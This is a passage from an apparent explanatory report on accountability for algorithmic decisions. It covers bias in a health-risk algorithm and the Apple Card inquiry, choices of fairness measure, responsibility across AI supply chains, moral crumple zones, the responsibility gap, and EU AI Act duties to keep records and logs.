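This was roughly true with cost as *Y*, but false with health as *Y*. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But about $1,801 a year less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. The study suggests several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting access to care, less trust in doctors, and doctors' prejudices.

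To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The choice of target made much less difference to accuracy. The patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic conditions model.

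Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. They reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Selecting at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

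The researchers could identify the cause because they had the software's inputs, its scores, its target and the patients' later health. They write that outsiders without the training data and the target "can only guess" at the mechanism. However, predicting cost was common practice, and an evaluation by the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they did it, so a datasheet entry such as "target: total medical expenditure" would have looked unremarkable. Recording the assumption that a patient's medical costs measure their medical need might have prompted a check. For high-risk systems, *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires a provider's data practices to address its assumptions about what the data measure and represent.

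Later work has returned to the case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to compare the three targets for bias. Investigators with limited access may therefore be able to make the same comparison, provided that someone has recorded the alternative outcomes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of input features affects a model whose target is flawed. For example, a long journey to the nearest clinic may reduce a patient's costs but not their needs, so adding the length of the journey to the model could make it better at predicting cost but worse at selecting patients.

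### The Apple Card investigation

Good records can also be evidence against an accusation of bias. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days, but its customer service staff could not explain the original limits.

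The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had treated women unlawfully. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, and analysed the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department looked for disparate treatment, the deliberate use of sex in a decision, and for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule produces unequal results. It found no evidence of either, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

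The bank could also explain its decision on everyone who had complained to the regulator, using factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. But the regulator criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Applicants had suspected discrimination partly because nobody would tell them what the bank's files showed.

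The New York State Department of Financial Services compared only people with equivalent credit characteristics, so its finding does not rule out bias in the characteristics themselves. If Obermeyer and colleagues had compared only patients with equivalent costs, they would have found almost nothing wrong. The department acknowledges that credit histories reflect past discrimination. For example, payday lenders typically do not report loans that customers repay, while unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports, so a borrower who depends on these lenders can damage her score but not improve it. The department's report also omits the figures from its statistical analysis and the method it used to establish applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

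### When only the results are visible

In both of those investigations, now several years old, the investigators had data from inside the organisation. A more recent case began outside the company. In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that Facebook's algorithm discriminates in selecting which users see a job advertisement, and France's equality regulator agreed in October. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, traces both decisions to an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements.

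Results like these can show that a bias exists, but not where it comes from. The same gap could come from records of which advertisements men and women clicked on in the past, from a target that rewards clicks, or from differences in what advertisers pay to reach each group. Each cause would need a different fix, and telling them apart requires the company's own records of its data, targets and tests. Engineers need to know the source to correct the bias, although a regulator may not need to know it to find discrimination.

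### Measuring bias without keeping sensitive data

Our lender can calculate the 5% and the 55% only if it knows which applicants belong to the minority. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally simpler. These restrictions protect people from misuse of their data but also make some discrimination harder to detect. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) describes a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

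A lender could instead guess each applicant's group from a surname or an address, but wrong guesses would distort the measured rates. Suppose the lender wrongly places 20 of the 100 minority applicants in the majority and 45 of the 900 majority applicants in the minority, and that these mistakes are unrelated to its decisions. The measured false-refusal rates would be about 6% for the majority and 37% for the minority, instead of 5% and 55%. The gap is still visible here, but a smaller one might disappear.

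The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, such as our lender, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that it be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reports, and the legislators restored that requirement, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

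Several conditions in the new Article 4a affect what an investigator will find later:

- The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job, and must record why. This leaves a dated explanation of what it was testing for.
- It must not let other parties receive or access the sensitive data. The lender knows its applicants and the vendor controls the model, so, read literally, the rule prevents the lender from sending applicants' ethnicity to the vendor for testing. The lender would have to do the comparison itself, using the vendor's scores.
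- It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first. After that, nobody can repeat the original comparison.

The lender should therefore keep the results after it deletes the data. Counts such as "45 of 900 and 55 of 100" identify nobody, and an investigator can use them years later if the lender has also kept the date, the model version, the cut-off, the method of assigning groups and the definition of a creditworthy applicant. Very small groups need more care, because a count of one or two may identify a particular person.

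Deployers may use the extended permission to look for bias, but it does not require anyone to do so. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias. Lenders have a reason not to test, because a test that reveals a gap creates a record that could be used as evidence against them. The regulation removes a legal obstacle to testing but does not change this incentive.

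### Choosing a measure of fairness

Even complete records would not determine which comparison matters. The mortgage example compared how often creditworthy applicants in each group were wrongly refused. Requiring these rates to be equal corresponds to what Kusner and Loftus call equality of opportunity. Another measure, demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same proportion of each group. A third compares how likely approved borrowers in each group are to repay.

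Suppose the lender repairs its system so that it wrongly refuses only 5% of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose also that each group includes 100 people who would not repay, and that the lender approves 20 of them.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 855 of 900 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Other applicants approved | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
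| Total approved | 875 (87.5%) | 115 (57.5%) |
| Approved borrowers who default | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 20 of 115 (17.4%) |

The system now has equal error rates, but it approves minority applicants at only 66% of the rate for majority applicants, and those it approves default more than seven times as often. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, and the lender would fail it if it applied to loans. These measures of fairness conflict because 90% of majority applicants in this example are creditworthy, compared with 50% of minority applicants. Better documentation cannot remove the conflict. A perfect predictor would reduce both groups' default rates to zero but would still approve 90% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants.

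The lender's files also cannot show whether that difference in creditworthiness is itself fair. Kusner and Loftus give the example of disabled people who find it harder to repay a loan because employers discriminate against them. A lender could satisfy equality of opportunity and still pass on the effects of that discrimination. Whether the lender should compensate for those effects is a question of law and policy.

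European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard that opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under the AI Act. She argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over both.

The lender should therefore record which measure it chose, who chose it, when and why, and its results on the measures it rejected. The date matters because, if the credit committee chose equal error rates only after seeing the results in the table, a regulator should ask whether it picked the one measure on which the lender did well. If the committee chose them before the test, the regulator can still dispute its reasons.

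## How do records connect a failure to the people and organisations responsible?

A regulator can use the credit committee's minutes to identify whom to question about the choice of fairness measure. Most failures are harder to trace to one group of people. The mortgage applicant refused because of a stranger's credit report could hold several parties responsible: the underwriter who confirmed the refusal, the lender, the vendor that wrote the search, the company that trained the model, or the credit bureau. Whether she is right depends partly on what she means by "responsible".

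### Four senses of responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, role, blame and legal liability, and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1968 work on the different kinds of responsibility.

People are causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. They are responsible by role if it was their job to look after the matter. They are to blame if they acted wrongly and have no good excuse, and they are liable if the law makes them pay compensation or a penalty. An engineer who wrote the search exactly as instructed helped cause the refusal but may deserve no blame. The lender might owe the applicant compensation even if all its staff were careful.

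| Sense | Question in the mortgage case | What records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did searching without an address lead to the refusal? | The order of events and, with a replay, whether the right report would have changed the score | Causes that nobody logged |
| Role | Who had to keep the search accurate? | Almost everything, through contracts, job descriptions and sign-offs | Whether that person had the means to do the job |
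| Blame | Should the underwriter have noticed the wrong address? | What she saw, knew and could do at the time | How much care was reasonable |
| Liability | Must the lender or the vendor compensate the applicant? | The facts to which the law applies | Which facts count, and who has to prove them |

Proving a cause takes more than a list of events. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out levels of record for AI agents. At one level, an investigator can put the steps behind a decision in order, which most monitoring tools already allow. At the next, the investigator can rerun a single step with a different action while holding the chance elements of the other steps fixed. An investigator needs records of this quality to determine which component caused a decision, but no provision of the EU's AI Act requires them. In the mortgage case, the investigator would substitute the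 applicant's own credit report and change nothing else. If the score fell from 71 to 58, the investigator would know that the wrong report had raised it.

Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. Under the traditional conditions described in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among alternatives. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists what an AI agent should record so that it can account for a task later, including the situation at each decision point, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. The same list would also work for recording human decisions.

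Even a complete file does not show whether an approval was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that tools linking an approval to its tests and requirements do not show whether that evidence was good enough. Suppose a manager at the vendor released the search after 20,000 successful trials, all on people with unusual names. The record could link the approval to every trial correctly, and somebody would still have to decide whether a competent manager should have asked about common names. That judgement should rest on the evidence available on the day of the release, so the file has to preserve the test report as the manager saw it.

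### Many hands

Blame is hard to assign when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. *A Tech Blame Game*, from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands". In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers raise a particular form of the problem, because organisations usually produce them and often include components made by others. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. So many programmers, managers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to tell what any key individual had done.

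The mortgage search could have a similar history. An analyst may have specified a search by name and date of birth, an engineer written it, a tester run the usual tests, a manager released it, and the lender's purchasing team accepted the vendor's assurances. Each could reasonably say that someone else was going to check. As a result, nobody may answer for the failure, or one person may answer for all of it. NEBHE warns that looking for a single culprit can hide serious problems in the system and make one person a scapegoat.

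Governance records counter this by attaching a name to each contribution. Suppose the vendor's own rules required a test on people who share a name and birthday, and its files contain these entries.

| Record | Invented entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of data services owns the credit search | Who had to keep it accurate |
| Approval | The head of product releases version 4 on 12 January, citing 20,000 trial searches | Who let it go live, and on what evidence |
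| Waiver, with reason | She postpones the test on shared names until 30 June, because the bureau's test data include no such people | That the vendor knew about the missing test |
| Accepted risk | "A few wrong matches a year", estimated by the head of data services | What harm the vendor expected, and who thought it tolerable |
| Handover | The vendor tells the lender on 15 January that staff must compare addresses on every report; the lender's operations manager acknowledges this | Who had to prevent wrong matches in the meantime |

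With all five entries, an investigator would ask the lender's operations manager why nobody told the underwriters to compare addresses. If the last entry were missing, the investigator would instead go to the head of product, who had made the release depend on a precaution the lender had never heard of. Ojewale and colleagues observe that failures often emerge where one organisation's work meets another's, and they want each handover logged as a separate event.

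Organisations often name owners in advance with a RACI matrix, a table that states who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, and who should be consulted or informed. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) combines such a matrix with developers' sign-offs on changes and with validation reports that a named quality manager must authorise. The sign-offs show who did a task, which may not be the person the matrix assigned it to. If someone else signed, the investigator should ask whether the owner had delegated the task or been bypassed.

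A record that names only a group, such as "approved by the risk committee", is less useful because it could refer to a dozen people. The minutes should then show who presented the evidence, who objected and what answer they received. Small technical choices need similar records. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* gives the example of a team deciding which features a model will use, and advises it to log which members took part and why they made their choice. This decision may determine whether a model uses postcodes, though few people would think of it as a governance decision.

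### From a log entry to a purpose

Names and technical logs are most useful when an investigator can connect them to what the system was meant to achieve. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) makes this connection the core of traceability, which requires establishing how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behaviour. Kroll derived software requirements from descriptions of traceability in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found that developers could not yet do everything the principle demands.

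In the mortgage case, the chain from purpose to event might have five links:

1. Goal: the lender decides each application on accurate facts about the applicant.
2. Requirement: the system must match each credit report to the right person.
3. Design: the system searches by name and date of birth.
4. Test: the search finds the right person in 20,000 trials.
5. Event: at 10:14 on 2 March, the search returns a stranger's report.

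A log that contains only the fifth link would show a search that ran as programmed, with no error message. Comparing it with the second link reveals the error, and the point where the chain breaks indicates whom to ask. If nobody wrote the requirement down, the investigator should speak to whoever specified the system. If the requirement was written down but no test covered shared names, the people who planned and approved the testing have to explain the omission. If the test failed and the vendor released the search anyway, the investigator should examine how the release was approved.

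This is more demanding than ordinary engineering traceability. A software standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between items such as requirements and tests. A complete set of such links could still leave out the goal. An engineer could trace every line of the search code to a requirement to "return a report within two seconds" and find nothing wrong.

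### What each company can see

As is usual with AI systems, several companies each control part of this chain, and none controls all of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that work on accountability had focused too much on single organisations. The companies in a chain may not know of each other. Yet most proposed rules assume that some entity has the power to control the system, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

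| Company | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Application, score received, cut-off, lending policy, underwriter's session, letter of refusal | Search code and tests, full prompt, how the model was trained |
| Vendor | Search rule, prompt, software versions, its own approvals and waivers, messages to and from the model | Why the lender chose 65, how underwriters use the score, how the model was trained |
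| Model developer | Training data, test results, release history, any instructions or filters it adds | What the lender's policy says, what happened to the applicant |

Each company can usually identify its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps those one step further away. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its accountability horizon. The lender knows the vendor and may know which model the vendor uses, but probably not who labelled the model's training data or whose servers it runs on. The model developer may not know that anyone uses its model for mortgages. It is hard for a company to know which records to keep if it does not know who will later ask it to explain its work.

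Of the companies involved, the lender has to justify the refusal to the applicant but has the least evidence of how the score was produced. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Jankov and Piernot (2026) separate two questions about a disputed decision: which organisation had the legal duty, and whether anyone can reconstruct how the decision was made. They think EU law is getting better at answering the first, while the second remains harder. Businesses that connect their software to an AI service often log what goes in and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing.

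The record of the refusal on 2 March was complete because the vendor shared its logs. If the lender had kept only inputs and outputs, its file would contain an application, the number 71 and the phrase "high existing commitments". The lender could still have apologised and reassessed the applicant, but it could not have determined whether the system had searched for the wrong person, the bureau had merged two people's debts, or the model had misread a correct report.

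*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why information gets lost along the chain. A supplier may know of a risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons, or it may not know that it has created one. The risk may also arise only when two companies' products interact, so that neither could have found it alone. System prompts can create this last kind of risk. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to a model, often without the others' knowledge. If the model developer's prompt says "be concise" and the vendor's says "mention any doubt about identity", the model might leave out the warning to keep its answer short. Neither instruction is faulty on its own, so neither company's own records would reveal the problem.

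Contracts make the problem worse. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers offering non-negotiable standard terms, in which they disclaim responsibility for the results of using their services but reserve the right to change or withdraw them. A small lender depends on such a provider far more than the provider depends on it, so it has little power to demand logs. Providers also tend to call themselves "processors" in contracts, even when they use the customer's data to improve their own products. Under data protection law, processors act only on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties.

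The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the actual situation outweighs the contract, and that several organisations can control parts of the same chain of processing. Evidence of who made a choice can therefore override a clause that attributes it to someone else. If the vendor's change log shows that its staff set the search fields and that customers could not alter them, a contract naming the lender as the sole decision-maker is weak evidence that the lender controlled the search.

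*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the invented records, the vendor contributed the faulty search, knew that nobody had tested it on shared names, controlled the code, and could have added an address. The lender knew about the precaution from 15 January and could have told its underwriters. The model developer was far less involved, though its model might have detected the mismatch. These findings depend on records from both sides of each handover. A lender that reads only its own files would probably conclude that its underwriter had been careless.

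Companies can see further along the supply chain by tracking data as they pass between organisations, and AI providers can ask new customers how they plan to use a service, as banks do. Cobbe and colleagues consider these measures useful but limited, since questions to customers reveal only a step or two of the chain. Three years later, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which.

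### When the sign-off absorbs the blame

The underwriter's name is the easiest to find in the mortgage file. She had the authority to overrule the system, opened only the summary, and confirmed the refusal four minutes later. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives reasons to be careful with such evidence. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation for working correctly.

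One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. The automated system received the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

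Time and practice mattered in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the plane. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

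Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in America, not legal liability, and she does not claim that the operators and pilots made no mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover, at least in theory. Investigators recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and their report covered training and the aircraft's feedback as well as the crew's actions, but these records did not prevent American news outlets from focusing too heavily on the pilots.

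Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, which displayed an error after delivering a dose. The error implied that the machine had delivered none, so technicians repeated the treatment. They could learn what had happened only from patients who felt pain. Months of inquiry had established that the software was at fault by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a well-publicised accident, when people can see what the operators did but not the history of the system's design.

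The decision record shows what the underwriter opened and when. To judge her fairly, the lender also needs a record of the conditions in which she worked:

- *Time available.* If her target was 60 files in a seven-hour day, she had seven minutes for each. Four minutes on one file would then be close to what her managers had asked for.
- *Information shown.* If the summary on her screen left out the address and the credit report required a separate login, the design discouraged the check that would have revealed the error.
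- *Real authority.* She may have had an "overrule" button but needed a manager's consent to use it, or received a poor appraisal for using it often.
- *Override rates.* The lender should know how often underwriters overrule the system, individually and as a group.

A low override rate can be hard to interpret. If underwriters overruled 12 of the 1,200 refusals the system recommended over three months, or 1%, the system might be nearly always right, or the underwriters might not really be checking. The lender could find out by planting test files with known errors. If underwriters caught only 6 of 50 mismatched credit reports, the review would be a poor safeguard no matter who was on duty.

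Comparing an underwriter's records with her colleagues' helps to show whether she was careless or the job was badly designed. If she opened the credit report in 5% of her files and her colleagues did so in 80% of theirs, she should explain the difference. If hardly anyone opened it, the lender should explain why, and in the invented case the person to ask would be the operations manager who acknowledged the vendor's warning in January.

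More detailed logging can shift blame towards reviewers. Software can record every click an underwriter makes, but a manager may set the target of 60 files in a conversation that leaves no trace. An investigator who follows the most detailed evidence will then focus on the underwriter, who has the least power. The lender should record who set the targets and who designed the screen as carefully as it records who pressed "confirm".

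### Is there a gap that no record can close?

Somebody was responsible for each failure discussed so far, even if that person was hard to find. Matthias argues that when a learning machine fails, there may be nobody responsible. He starts from the ordinary rule that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer hands control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the device will do. A simple object like a candle needs no written manual because people already know how it behaves. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have not accepted that a candle may explode.

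A machine that keeps learning while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's operator did not command it. Errors are also unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error, so the mistake is not a defect in the usual sense. Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be blamed justly and society will not give up such machines.

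Requiring a person to check every output would not solve the problem. Matthias calls this the trivial solution and rejects it for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because the system is meant to work where no expert is available. If a reviewer is present but cannot keep up with the machine or lacks the information it has, a sign-off records them as responsible without giving them real control over the output, which produces the crumple zone that Elish describes.

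A better reply is to look at earlier decisions. Kroll argues that people choose a mechanism and judge it fit for a purpose, even when they cannot understand how it works. Somebody chose a lift that learns by trial and error, decided how long it could ignore a call, and decided whether to install an alarm for long waits, even though they did not choose to strand the executive. If the records show that engineers proposed a five-minute limit and a manager rejected it to save money, there is a person to blame, although nobody could have predicted the particular incident.

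Matthias anticipates part of this reply in his footnotes. He grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but considers that a different point. He adds that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts performing almost perfectly, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This is the weakest part of his argument. Suppose the credit committee approved a system that it knew would wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. For every 1,000 such applicants, it accepted about 50 wrong refusals without knowing whose they would be. The committee can properly answer for accepting that rate, for its reasons, and for whether it gave those 50 people a way to appeal, and a record of the decision makes it possible to question the committee on these points.

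The reply applies with more force to today's language models than to Matthias's lift, because developers usually fix a model's internal numbers before release and so can test and keep the version that customers use. But a fixed model can still behave in ways its developers did not expect, and agents that store memories do change in use. Today's equivalent of the operating manual is the provider's statement of intended use. A warning that users must check every answer does not make the system's behaviour predictable, so it transfers responsibility to users without the control that should accompany it.

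Records of design and deployment choices therefore close much of the gap, but only where somebody foresaw the risk or ought to have looked for it. Some harms remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even after careful testing and with sensible limits in place, and good records would show that no one was to blame for them. Matthias himself accepts this result for an ordinary accident, in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm and society bears the loss. It is less acceptable when the loss falls on one refused applicant or injured patient. Somebody still has the job of explaining the harm and repairing the system, and the law can make a company pay without proof of fault. According to Jotwell, some scholars have proposed this for algorithmic systems because of the problem of many hands.

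## What does the law require to be recorded, kept and disclosed?

Even where the law makes a company pay without proof of fault, a claimant has to show what the company's system did. Whether that evidence exists often depends on which records the company had to keep. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed record-keeping rules, but most of them do not apply yet.

### The European dates

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second is systems that are products, or safety components of products, that need outside certification under the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover products such as medical devices and lifts.

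The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to keep a technical file or a log for a high-risk system.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 and does not change its design could avoid the duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

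| Duty in the AI Act | Record, and who writes it | Who may read it | Minimum time kept | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Design, data, tests and changes; the provider | National authorities; a certification body, if one is involved | 10 years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic record of events; the system itself | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls; authorities on request | Six months | Same dates |
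| Supply of information (Article 25) | Documentation, known faults, technical access; the original provider or a supplier | The provider of the high-risk system | None set | Same dates |
| General-purpose models (Article 53) | Model documentation, and a summary of the training content; the model's provider | Authorities on request; companies building on the model; the public, for the summary only | None set in the Act | 2 August 2025 |
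| Incident report (Article 73) | Account of a serious incident; the provider | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | None set | In effect, the high-risk dates |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision; the deployer | The affected person, on request | None set | In effect, 2 December 2027 |

The July regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but it did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, which concern those systems. Both articles therefore formally apply already, but they seem to have no practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

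### The technical file

The provider must complete the technical file before selling the system, and then keep the file up to date. According to Recital 71, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, such information is essential for tracing how a system works and checking that it complies.

Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including many of the records that investigators in the earlier examples needed. The provider must describe its main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. Such an entry would have shown that the American health algorithm predicted cost. The file must describe the training data in datasheets, including where the data came from and how people labelled them. It must report accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Test reports must be dated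 and signed by the people responsible, so an investigator can find out who vouched for a result.

Neither deployers nor people affected by the system have a general right to see this file. Deployers do receive instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file unless an authority asks for it. The authority can also demand the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

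A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use, for instance because the system performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider then does not need a full technical file. According to Lewis Silkin, it must still document its assessment before release, and authorities may ask to see it. The assessment matters to an investigator because, if it was wrong, it would explain why the other records are missing.

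Smaller companies can write a simpler file. The July regulation requires the Commission to produce a short form, which certification bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized firms can use it, and so can a new category, small mid-caps, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They must still address every element of Annex IV, so the amount of detail lost will depend on the form. A company's size poorly predicts the harm its product can do, since a firm of 100 people can sell hiring software that rejects a million applicants.

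### What Article 12 leaves open

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in operation.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring, hiring or any other use, so it does not require a record of the human reviewer in those cases. It does not mention the model version, the prompt, the settings, the retrieved documents or the output for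 any system.

A provider could argue that logging error rates and crashes is enough to monitor its system. An authority could answer that nobody can identify a risk without the inputs and outputs. The requirement that traceability be "appropriate to the intended purpose" gives the authority's argument some support. But none of the three purposes is to let a person contest a decision, and the Act might not require most of the entries that made the record of the mortgage refusal useful.

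A technical standard is supposed to fill in these details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Companies can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method meets the requirement.

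The logging standard is still a draft. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part covers logging, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition would help an inspector who suspects that a vendor changed its software without disclosing it. It would help a rejected applicant less, because a system can match the marketed version and still use the wrong person's data.

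Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability its system needs, using a table of questions about the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep logs long enough for people to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also requires providers to keep reconsidering which events to log.

Many of its examples of events, such as changes in a temperature reading, processor use or security status, suit machines better than decisions about people. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that it also covers changes outside the system, such as a change of users. The definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. A vendor could therefore log that a reviewer confirmed a refusal without opening the credit report, though the definition alone does not require this.

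The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical side of logging. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft, but that neither document was finished. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed both as under development.

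The Commission originally wanted the whole set of standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. The logging standard is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the first high-risk duties start.

To save time, the standards bodies may skip the usual final vote if the national bodies respond positively. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explain that they would then address comments in the version after the one about to appear. Anyone who objected this year that the logging draft neglects affected people might therefore have to wait for a second edition. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had pressed the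 Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies work.

### Ten years for the file, six months for the log

*Article 18*, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider to keep the technical file and its quality management documents available to authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Other laws can change this period. For example, data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data, and banks must keep AI logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

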